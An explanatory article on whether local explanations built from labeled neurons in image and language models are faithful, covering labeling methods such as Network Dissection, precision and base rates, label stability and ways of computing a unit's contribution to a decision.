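# Do explanations built from labeled neurons faithfully describe why a model decided?

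## From a neuron's label to an explanation of one decision

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training determines the calculations but attaches no meaning to the numbers in between. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work, look for the inputs that make one of these numbers large, write a short description of what those inputs have in common, and use it as a label. Many then use the labels to explain single decisions, for example by saying that the network classified a photograph as a bedroom because it detected a bed. Such explanations are hard to check, since a correct label does not guarantee a correct explanation.

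### Units, activations and scores

Labels are given to *units*. A unit is anything inside a network that produces one number per input, or one per position in the input, and that number is its *activation*. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts single neurons, channels of image networks, weighted combinations of neurons, and features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as units. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. A channel in an image network applies the same small calculation at every position of the image, so it produces a grid of activations called an *activation map*. A neuron in a language model produces one activation for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

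A classifier uses these activations to compute an *output score* for every possible class, then chooses the class with the highest score. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It was trained with labels for scenes but not for objects, yet one of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer responded to airplanes. A cutoff on that unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy on a different set of photographs. Labeling at least some units therefore seems justified.

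### How a unit gets its label

The procedure that later methods start from is Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built around a collection of images called Broden. Broden joins several older image sets that mark, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears: here is a bed, here a lamp, here wood. For one unit, the procedure runs like this:

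1. Pass every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image, filling in the missing values by interpolation, and keep only the region above the threshold.
4. Compare the kept regions with the regions marked for one concept. Over the whole dataset, divide the number of pixels that lie in both by the number that lie in either. The result is the intersection over union (IoU), which runs from 0 to 1.
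5. Repeat for every concept and keep the one with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the marked beds cover 3,000, and 500 pixels lie in both, the IoU for "bed" is 500 / 3,500, or about 0.14. The airplane unit scored 0.09, above the cutoff of 0.04. That cutoff is stricter than it looks because the threshold in step 2 keeps a unit's regions small. A concept that fills 5% of all pixels cannot reach an IoU much above 0.10, even if every pixel in the unit's regions lies on it.

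In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units were the right things to label by rotating a layer of 256 units, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of all of them without losing information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so the original units matched nameable concepts better than random mixtures do. Human raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. The labeling procedure cannot produce a label for anything missing from the Broden dataset.

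Later methods mostly try to remove that dependence on marked images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no marked regions because it uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space so that a program can measure how well a word matches a picture. The method scores every image in a collection against each of 20,000 common English words, records the unit's activation on the same images, and picks the word whose scores best track the activations.

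OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) presented labels that GPT-4 wrote for every neuron in GPT-2, and called them imperfect. To write each label, GPT-4 received text excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and described what they shared. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that researchers now use the same method to label SAE features. They warn that a label's wording depends heavily on the prompt and on the model that writes it.

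The newest image methods generate their own test pictures. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on those pictures is the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose a better concept. For one unit, the proposals went from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

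### From labels to a sentence about one photograph

In the last step of many image classifiers, the network averages each unit's activation map into one number, multiplies it by the unit's weight for a class, and adds up the products to score that class. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore use the weight between a unit and a class to describe the unit's contribution to that class. *NeuroView* (2021) similarly uses a linear classifier whose weights indicate which units matter most for each class, and it takes the units' names from Network Dissection. These weights are the same for every image, so an explanation of how the model classified one photograph must also include the units' activations on that photograph.

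Suppose such a classifier gives a photograph a score of 8.0 for "bedroom", made up as follows:

| Unit's label | Activation | Weight for "bedroom" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| lamp | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| painting | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| all other units together | | | 4.0 |
| **Total** | | | **8.0** |

A developer who wants to give users a readable explanation will probably drop the last part and write, "The model said 'bedroom' because it saw a bed, a lamp and a painting." This is a *local explanation*, an account of why the model gave one output for one input.

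The *contribution* of a unit is the amount by which its activation raised or lowered the score on this input, relative to a stated baseline. Here the baseline is zero, and switching off the bed unit while leaving the others alone lowers the score from 8.0 to 5.0, so its contribution is 3.0. If the baseline were instead the unit's average activation over all photographs, and that average were 0.5, its contribution would be (2.0 − 0.5) × 1.5, or 2.25. This multiplication works only for units that feed directly into the final sum, because the activations of units in earlier layers go through further calculations before they affect the score.

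### Three claims in one sentence

The word "because" in the developer's sentence packs together three claims about the bed unit:

- **The label fits the unit.** Across all inputs, the unit responds to beds.
- **The labeled thing caused the activation.** The unit was active on this photograph because a bed was in it.
- **The activation moved the output.** It raised the score for "bedroom".

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

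An explanation can mislead when a neuron's label fits poorly. Mu and Andreas found a unit that Network Dissection had labeled "bullring". When they allowed labels that combine several concepts, the best description was a long list of sports grounds, including tennis courts and baseball fields, and the IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17. On a photograph of a bullring, the ring may well activate this unit, and the activation may well raise the right score. But the explanation would still mislead anyone who used it to guess what the network does with a tennis court. This unit was not a rare exception, since 31% of the 128 units that Mu and Andreas inspected by hand fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

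Recent labeling methods have the same problem. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, describe a unit whose most activating images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". When they generated new pictures of each, the unit's activation rate was 0.98 for the coats and 0.26 for the beards.

A label that fits a unit in general can still be wrong for a particular activation. Network Dissection chooses a label from the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, and the 2.0 in the bedroom example may be far below that range. A unit that responds strongly to beds might respond weakly to any large soft surface, so the 2.0 could come from a cushioned bench. Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024) objected in *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* that labels computed over a whole dataset ignore what matters for an individual image. They measured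 the overlap on the image itself, which shows that the unit was active where the bed is, but not that the bed was the reason.

A model can base its decision on something missing from the image. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. They trained a tiny network to sort images by whether they contain a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to red and blue pixels and a negative one to green. Standard explanation methods highlighted the red and blue pixels, which did supply the activation, but missed the green pixel, whose presence or absence determined the correct answer.

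Hesse and colleagues looked for the same thing in ordinary image classifiers. They took the 100 images that most activated each unit and pasted small patches into a corner. In the VGG19 network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with patches chosen because they activated the unit least. The small drop with random patches shows that the larger drop wasn't simply the result of pasting something into the image. Similarly, a "bed" unit that sofas suppress could owe part of its 2.0 to the absence of a sofa, in which case "it saw a bed" would be an incomplete explanation. It is less clear how often classifiers depend on such absences in practice, because Hesse and colleagues give examples rather than a count.

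A unit can respond to beds, and to the bed in this very photograph, yet have no effect on the model's output for "bedroom". The simplest reason would be that its weight for that class is zero. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes information that a network encodes from information that it uses. Its test took a neuron with a label such as "years" and a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the neuron's activation with its value on a different prompt, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match that other prompt. The test found no evidence that GPT-2 XL neurons carried the concepts named in GPT-4's labels through to the answer. Many of those labels also fitted their neurons badly, so the failures may come partly from wrong labels and not only from unused neurons.

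Other labeled units do affect a model's decisions. Bau and colleagues (2020) studied a scene classifier that could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. When they switched off the four units most important to that class, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, accuracy fell to 64.0%. This drop is an average over many photographs of scenes, so it doesn't show how much the snow unit affected the decision on any one photograph.

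Showing that a concept was active does not measure its effect on the decision. Guan and colleagues tested whether the concepts found in the units on misclassified photographs resembled the wrong scene more than the right one. They did in 78.5% of cases when each scene had a broad list of concepts, but in only 51.4%, about chance, when the list was limited to concepts that set a scene apart. The comparison uses no weights, so it can show that the concept names fit the decision but not that the units produced it. For language models, *ADAG* (2026) describes the text that activates a neuron separately from the continuations that the neuron promotes or suppresses.

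A unit can also raise an answer's score without determining the outcome. If "hotel room" had scored 7.9 on the same photograph, and the bed unit had added 3.0 to that score too, the bed unit would have made no difference between the two leading answers.

### Faithfulness, completeness and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether it is faithful or the model was right. *Completeness* is the share of the model's output that the units in the explanation account for. In the bedroom example, the three named units supply 4.0 of the 8.0 points, so completeness is 50%.

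Small changes to the example show how the three can differ. Suppose 3.5 of the unnamed 4.0 points come from a unit that responds to a photo agency's watermark. The developer's sentence is as plausible as before, since people expect beds and lamps in a bedroom, and its statements about the three named units are still accurate, but it omits the largest single contribution. A sentence that mentioned the watermark would be closer to the truth, but many readers would find it absurd. Now suppose instead that the developer lists every unit but labels them carelessly. Completeness rises to 100%, but the explanation is unfaithful.

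Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They conclude that human judgments of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that every explanation simplifies and will therefore be wrong somewhere, so researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

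Measuring that degree remains difficult. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers have to rely on indirect measures whose results can vary across tasks and models. Explanations built from labeled units have the advantage that part of them can be checked directly. In the bedroom classifier, anyone with access to the network can read the activations and weights and confirm that one unit added 3.0 points. It remains uncertain whether "bed" accurately describes what that unit detects, and what the 4.0 points without a label represent.

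### Building the names in

A designer can also name a model's units before training instead of afterward. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the *concept bottleneck model* (CBM), in which each unit in one layer stands for one chosen concept and a final classifier computes the decision from that layer. Training requires examples with concept labels as well as the usual task labels, for instance bedroom photographs labeled for whether they contain a bed. Because concept labels are expensive, some newer versions take their concepts from a dictionary or a language model and use CLIP to estimate how strongly each one is present.

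A bedroom classifier of this kind would have no 4.0 points from unnamed units, because its whole score would have to pass through the named ones. Its explanations could still be unfaithful. A unit trained to predict "bed" may respond to something else in a given photograph, and its value can carry extra information about the scene, a problem known as leakage. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. They give the example of attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a language model draws on each word of its input. Some researchers had treated these weights as explanations, but later experiments cast doubt on that use.

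## Checking that the label fits the neuron

A label such as "bed" is a claim about every input the unit might receive, so a fair check needs inputs that weren't used to choose the label. For each image or text, the checker needs to know the unit's activation and whether the labeled thing is present. The checker also chooses a cutoff above which the unit counts as firing. Each input then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it contains a bed and whether the unit fires.

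Vague wording can make a label hard to check. Huang and colleagues noted that over 30% of the labels GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL neurons contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Under the broader reading, the neuron seems to miss more of the concept, but more of its odd activations count as correct.

### Recall

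*Recall* is how often the unit fires on inputs that contain the labeled thing. Low recall often means the label is too broad. For instance, a unit that responds only to birds in flight won't fire on photographs of perched birds, which shows that "bird" is the wrong label.

Labels based on the examples that activate a unit most strongly are prone to this error, because those examples usually have several things in common. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) describe a unit that responds to spider webs. Almost all the images that activate it most strongly also show a spider, and existing methods labeled it "spider" or "garden spider". Images generated from those labels did not activate the unit strongly.

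To address this, the method pairs each strong image with a *contrastive example*, the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below its average. A model that reads images and writes text is given both sets and describes what only the first one contains. To choose among the resulting labels, the method uses CLIP to represent images and labels as vectors. From each strong image's vector, it subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the contrastive image's vector, then picks the label closest to what remains. For the web unit, it picked "spider web".

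Units were 14% more active on average on pictures generated from labels chosen with contrastive examples than on pictures generated from labels chosen by the same method without them, and 6% more active than on pictures generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels. The benefit on real photographs was much smaller. When contrastive examples also helped generate the candidate labels, the correlation between a unit's activation and the estimated presence of the labeled thing rose only from 0.253 to 0.257. A method that uses no contrastive examples but fits its labels to the whole range of activations reached 0.28.

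Subtracting contrastive images can also remove the correct label. One unit responded to elephants, and its contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat. The subtraction removed what the animals had in common, so the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. In a test on skin lesions, the two sets of images were so alike that full subtraction gave worse labels than half-strength subtraction.

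High activation on generated pictures is evidence only of recall. An image generator given the words "spider web" draws spider webs, so its pictures cannot show what else makes the unit fire. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests on generated inputs therefore favor labels that are too narrow.

### Precision and base rates

*Precision* is the share of the inputs on which the unit fires that contain the labeled thing. It can be low even when recall is high. Suppose that beds appear in 5% of images, and that the unit fires on 90% of these and on 8% of the rest. In 10,000 images, the counts are:

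| | Unit fires | Unit does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No bed | 760 | 8,740 | 9,500 |
| **Total** | **1,210** | **8,790** | **10,000** |

Recall is 450 / 500, or 90%, but precision is only 450 / 1,210, or 37%. The unit rarely fires on an image without a bed, but there are 19 times as many images without beds as with them. Precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of images with beds, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of other images on which the unit fires. On a property rental site where 60% of photographs show a bed, the same unit would have a precision of 94%. A precision figure therefore applies only to sets of images in which the concept is about as common as it was in the test.

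A local explanation depends on precision, which is how often a bed is present when the unit fires, because the developer in the earlier example knows that the unit fired and tells the user that the model saw a bed. Recall measures the reverse, how often the unit fires when a bed is present. Low precision is less harmful when the user can see a bed in the photograph, but even then the bed may not be why the unit fired. If whatever makes the unit fire on 8% of other images is just as common in images with beds, the unit would fire on about 8% of those even if it didn't respond to beds.

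Huang et al. and Oikarinen et al. use "precision" and "recall" the other way around, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will fire. In this section's terms, checking whether a unit's strongest examples fit the label measures precision, but only at the very top of the unit's activation range. It doesn't estimate precision for the moderate activations that most explanations involve.

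*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measured how often labeled units fire on the wrong images. The study covered the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier, using labels from an automated search through about two million categories. For each label, the researchers collected Google Images results and counted how often the unit fired on images with and without the labeled thing. The unit labeled "central reservation", the strip that divides a road, fired on 95.5% of images with one and 85.0% of images without. When they counted only activations above 40% of the unit's maximum, the rate on images without one fell to 19.7%, and with a 60% cutoff it fell to 2.9%.

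Dalal and colleagues call this second figure the error margin and treat it as the chance that a detection is wrong. The unit labeled "buffet" fired above 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of images without a buffet, so they infer that at most about 12.4% of such detections are wrong. That would hold only if at least half of all images showed a buffet. If 1% did, then 100 of 10,000 images would show a buffet, and the unit would fire on at most 84 of them, since its recall was 83.6% even with a cutoff of zero. It would also fire on 1,225 of the other 9,900, so more than 90% of its detections would be wrong. The margins are useful measurements, but a user also needs a base rate to judge how far to trust a label.

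In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested 300 neuron labels from a language model, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8 under OpenAI's method, the top 0.6% of labeled neurons. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that each label covered, and the researchers tested the neuron on sentences containing them. They also searched a large text collection for passages on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each passage fit the label. On average, neurons fired on 64% of the text that fit their label (recall), and 50% of the text on which they fired fit the label (precision). One neuron labeled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Precision on ordinary text may be lower still, because many of the test sentences were written to contain the labeled concept.

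Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's neuron labels by swapping activations between prompts. On most tasks, swapping the neurons chosen by label changed the model's answers no more reliably than swapping random neurons. Swapping neurons whose measured activations tracked the relevant concept changed the answers far more reliably, which suggests that the labels were partly responsible for the poor result.

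### Units with several meanings

A common cause of low precision is that a unit is *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. If a unit fires on beds and buses, the label "bed" has high recall, but every bus is a false detection. The label "bed or bus" would solve the problem for the unit as a whole, but an explanation of one photograph would still need to establish which of the two was present and made the unit fire.

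Another approach requires several units to agree. Dalal and colleagues had three units labeled "skyscraper". One of them fired above 20% of its maximum on 21.9% of images without a skyscraper, but all three did so on only 3.0%. Requiring all three to fire reduced recall, measured with a cutoff of zero, only from 99.4% to 95.4%. The explanation then has to refer to the group, because the evidence no longer supports a claim about any single unit.

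### Ordinary activations

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's work its strongest activations account for. They set each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. Loss is a measure of error that also takes the network's confidence into account. They then sorted the images by the channel's activation and added up the size of its effects:

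| Images, starting with the strongest activation | Average share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 15 images, the number that one popular labeling method uses, had about nine times as much effect as 15 average images, but more than 99% of the channel's effect came from other images. These figures combine helpful and harmful effects on the network's performance, so they do not show how much weak activations matter to the score for any one class.

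A unit can respond to different concepts at different activation levels. One channel in ResNet-50 responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. If it were labeled "snow" based on its strongest examples, an explanation of how the model classified a photograph of a dog indoors would wrongly include snow. Instead of relying on the strongest examples, Oikarinen and Weng describe each unit as a weighted sum of concepts and fit the weights to all of its activations.

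A more direct check is to divide the unit's activation range into bands, draw random images from each, and measure the label's precision in each band. Anyone explaining the model's decision about a photograph can then look up the precision for the band that contains the unit's activation on it. A label may be reliable above a certain activation and useless below it.

### Single scores for a label

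Researchers usually compare labels with a single score, but many of these scores cannot detect a bad label. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that fires only on the three pets. A score based on precision gives the maximum to "animal" as well as "pet", because every image on which the unit fires shows an animal. A score based on recall gives the maximum to "dog", because the unit fires on every dog. IoU gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal".

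Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests and applied them to 18 scores. Both tests start with a concept that fits a unit well and a list of the inputs that contain it. The missing labels test removes half of the list at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. They ran the tests on units from image and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell more than 90% of the time in every test.

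Only five scores passed:

- Pearson correlation
- cosine similarity
- IoU
- the F1 score, which combines precision and recall
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines them across all cutoffs

Checking a label only against the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, perhaps the most common way to evaluate labels, never detected the extra labels. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the label and the unit agree, failed both tests. When a concept is rare, most inputs neither contain it nor activate the unit, so even a poor label agrees with the unit on those inputs. On units that fired on more than 10% of inputs, every score passed the extra labels test except the one based on the strongest activations. Firing rate matters for SAEs because their training encourages features to fire rarely.

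The tests also help explain why OpenAI's score was a poor guide to the F1 score among the 300 neurons that Huang and colleagues studied. The correlation between the two was −0.1, though all 300 neurons had high OpenAI scores, which would tend to weaken any correlation. OpenAI's method compared real activations with those that GPT-4 predicted from the label, but on only ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can show up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts do, the chance is about 0.5%. Oikarinen and colleagues found that a correlation computed on such a mixture of strongly activating and random examples detected the extra labels for only 60% of real units.

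Correlation over all inputs avoids this problem but requires someone to judge whether the concept is present in each one. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced the work by showing paid raters only a sample of images. Images were more likely to enter the sample if the unit was strongly active and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, detected the concept. The calculation then gave those images less weight to correct for their overrepresentation.

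The base-rate problem also arises with human judgments. On images with known contents, individual raters were wrong 13% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a concept, such a rater would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others. A majority vote among three such raters, if their errors were independent, would still produce about 95 correct marks and 458 wrong ones. The study therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the votes with an estimate of how common the concept is. For a concept in 1% of images, the chance that it is present is 75% if all three raters mark it, but only 6% if two do.

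With these corrections, the study compared popular labeling methods on two image models. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums performed best overall, ahead of newer methods in which a language model writes the label. The research group that ran the comparison also developed the weighted-sum method.

### Changing the images

A label that scores well on one set of images may score worse than a different label on another set. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large this risk is by adapting the statistical theory of machine learning. The theory can be adapted because labeling can be treated as training in reverse, a search for a human label that fits a neuron rather than a network that fits human labels.

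Suppose a method chooses from |*C*| candidate labels using *n* images drawn at random from the population of interest. If it scores labels by accuracy, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured score is within *r* of its true value, where

*r* = √( ln(2|*C*| / δ) / 2*n* ).

The measured score might be up to *r* too high for the chosen label and up to *r* too low for the best one, so the chosen label is at most 2*r* worse than the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, *r* is about 0.01, so the chosen label is at most about 0.02 worse.

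For IoU, *n* counts only the images in which the unit fires or the concept appears. If there are 500 of these, *r* rises to 0.10, and the chosen label could score 0.2 lower than the best one. That margin is large, since many accepted labels have an IoU below 0.2. The guarantee is therefore weak for rare concepts, and recall is especially hard to measure for them. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, the unit fired on 5% of images and the concept appeared in 0.1%. Out of 10,000 images, about 500 would help to estimate precision and only 10 to estimate recall.

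A practical test of stability is the *bootstrap*. Yan and colleagues drew 100 new collections from the original images, each the same size as the original, with some images repeated and others left out. They ran the labeling method on each collection and counted how often every label won. The most frequent label won in the following share of runs, averaged over units:

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
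|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 79% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 91% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 28% |

Neither method was more stable on every network. Yan and colleagues suggest replacing the single label with a *concept set*, which adds labels, most frequent first, until they cover a chosen share of the runs. With Network Dissection, covering 90% of the runs took an average of 1.3 labels on ViT-B/16 and 7.0 on ConvNeXt-Base, so a single label on ConvNeXt-Base would leave out an average of six others.

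They also prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label, but the proof assumes the right label is among the candidates and beats all others by a clear margin. A polysemantic unit may have no such label. A method that always makes the same mistake would also look perfectly stable.

Resampling one collection cannot show how the results would change with a different kind of image. Dalal and colleagues tested for such changes by repeating their measurements on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, a collection of scenes whose annotations they had extended. At a cutoff of 20% of the maximum, the "buffet" unit fired on 12.4% of Google's images without a buffet and 25.8% of ADE20K's. For "building", where they required two units to fire together, the rate fell from 12.3% to 5.2%. The rate was significantly lower on ADE20K for only 15 of the 33 concepts at that cutoff. In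 a further test, they found that the margins carry over to ADE20K, but they included only the concepts that had already shown a significant fall, so the test does not support that conclusion for the rest. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that whole explanations can also change when the concept dataset changes.

### Accurate labels that divide a concept arbitrarily

Two labels can each pass these checks and still mislead when read together. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for reviewing the labels of SAE features. Three interpretability researchers used it on 16,384 features from one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B. The tool finds pairs of features that may represent similar concepts and shows the texts that activate them side by side.

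One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". It seemed to fire on every such word except "state", an exception that reflects no meaningful distinction. Another feature fired only on "state". Each label accurately described its feature's activations, so a reviewer who looked at one feature at a time would have found nothing wrong.

Such a split can mislead anyone explaining a single output. The first feature is inactive on the word "state", so a reader who knows only its label might conclude that the model had not detected the prefix. When an explanation traces a language model's answer through a circuit of labeled features, the effect of one concept could also be divided between two labels and look smaller than it is.

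These splits seem to be rare. The three researchers' sessions found them in 57, 18 and 42 features. These counts are rough because each researcher judged only 59 to 79 pairs, and a simple classifier extended those judgments to the rest. The classifier's categories also agreed poorly with a reference set that one of the tool's developers had prepared with help from a language model.

Features with no coherent pattern were far more common, at 43% to 46% of the total in each session. When Kim and colleagues replaced human judgment with cutoffs on automated scores, the cutoffs misclassified 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set as well explained.

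No label can fit a feature like that. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that scoring a label makes it hard to separate the label's quality from the unit's interpretability. A low score may mean that the unit needs a better label or that it should have none. In the *DECODE* sessions, all three researchers attributed most failures to the features themselves, and rewriting the labels would not fix those failures.

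## Computing and testing each neuron's contribution to a decision

An accurately labeled neuron may have had no effect on a particular decision. To find out whether it did, researchers can calculate the neuron's contribution and then test that calculation by changing the neuron or the input.

### Exact contributions in the last layer

Contributions are easiest to calculate in the last layer because each class score there is a plain sum, as Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, use in their own method. If *a*(*u*) is the activation of unit *u*, *w*(*u*, *c*) its weight for class *c*, and *b*(*c*) a constant for that class, the score is

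*s*(*c*) = *b*(*c*) + Σ *w*(*u*, *c*) × *a*(*u*).

If *r*(*u*) is the unit's baseline activation, its contribution is *w*(*u*, *c*) × (*a*(*u*) − *r*(*u*)). The calculation is exact, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. In the bedroom example, the bed unit contributed 3.0 relative to zero and 2.25 relative to its average over all photographs. If its average over bedroom photographs were 1.9, just below its activation of 2.0 in this photograph, it would contribute only 0.15 relative to that average. The bed would then help explain why this photograph scored higher than a typical photograph, but not why it scored higher than a typical bedroom.

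Other possible baselines include a blurred copy of the image and a random sample of training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide a prediction into contributions. It argues that every such method depends on choices like that of the baseline, and that researchers should report these choices with the result.

### Why this class and not another

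Suppose the runner-up for the bedroom photograph is "hotel room", with weights of 1.5 for the bed unit, 0.6 for the lamp unit and 0.1 for the painting unit. Its other units add 3.4. The two scores then compare as follows:

| Unit's label | Contribution to "bedroom" | Contribution to "hotel room" | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| lamp | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| painting | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
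| all other units together | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **8.0** | **7.05** | **0.95** |

Of the units named in the explanation, the bed unit contributes the most to the bedroom score, but it contributes nothing to the lead over "hotel room". Most of that lead comes from unnamed units. "Because it saw a bed" may therefore be a good explanation of why the model didn't choose "kitchen", but it doesn't explain why the model didn't choose "hotel room".

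The lead also matters because classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with a formula that depends only on the differences between scores. A lead of 0.95 makes "bedroom" about 2.6 times as probable as "hotel room". Switching off the bed unit lowers the scores to 5.0 and 4.05, but the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same. Adding 10 to the bed unit's weight for every class would raise its contribution to "bedroom" from 3.0 to 23.0 without changing any probability. An explanation should therefore name the class it is comparing against, usually the runner-up or the class the user expected.

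Experiments on language models often measure this kind of difference from the start. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) studies how GPT-2 Small judges film reviews by subtracting the model's score for "awful" as the next word from its score for "wonderful".

### Contributions in earlier layers

For units in earlier layers, which have no single weight for a class, there are three common ways to measure a contribution:

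- **Gradient times activation.** The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the activation estimates the effect of the whole activation, relative to zero.
- **Integrated gradients.** The checker blends a baseline input, such as a black image, into the photograph in small steps. At each step, the checker multiplies the gradient by the change in the unit's activation, then adds up the results.
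- **Ablation.** The checker sets the activation to a baseline value and runs the rest of the network again.

For hidden units, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, named the second measure *conductance*. If *F* is the score, *y* the unit's activation and α the position on the path from the baseline input (0) to the photograph (1), conductance is

∫ (∂*F*/∂*y*) × (d*y*/dα) dα, taken from α = 0 to α = 1.

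The original formula added up a separate term for every pixel. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that applying integrated gradients directly to the units gives the same result with less computation.

The three measures can all disagree. Suppose a bed unit has an activation of 1 and a pillow unit 0.5, and the score is 3 × min(bed + pillow, 1), so that it stops rising once the two activations add up to 1. The score is then 3. If both activations rise from zero in proportion along the path, the contributions are:

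| | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients | Ablation to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed unit | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Pillow unit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **0** | **3** | **1.5** |

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, and the gradients here are zero because the activations add up to 1.5, well past the point where small changes affect the score. Ablation measures the effect of removing one unit while the others stay on, and removing the pillow unit has no effect because the bed unit can produce the full score alone. Integrated gradients cover the part of the path from the baseline where the score was still rising, and divide the whole rise between the two units. These shares add up to the total difference from the baseline, a property called "completeness" in the literature. Completeness is different from how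 much of the output the units named in an explanation account for.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation can also overstate a neuron's contribution. If the score were max(*y* − 1, 0) and the activation *y* were 1.1, the score would be 0.1, but the product would be 1.1.

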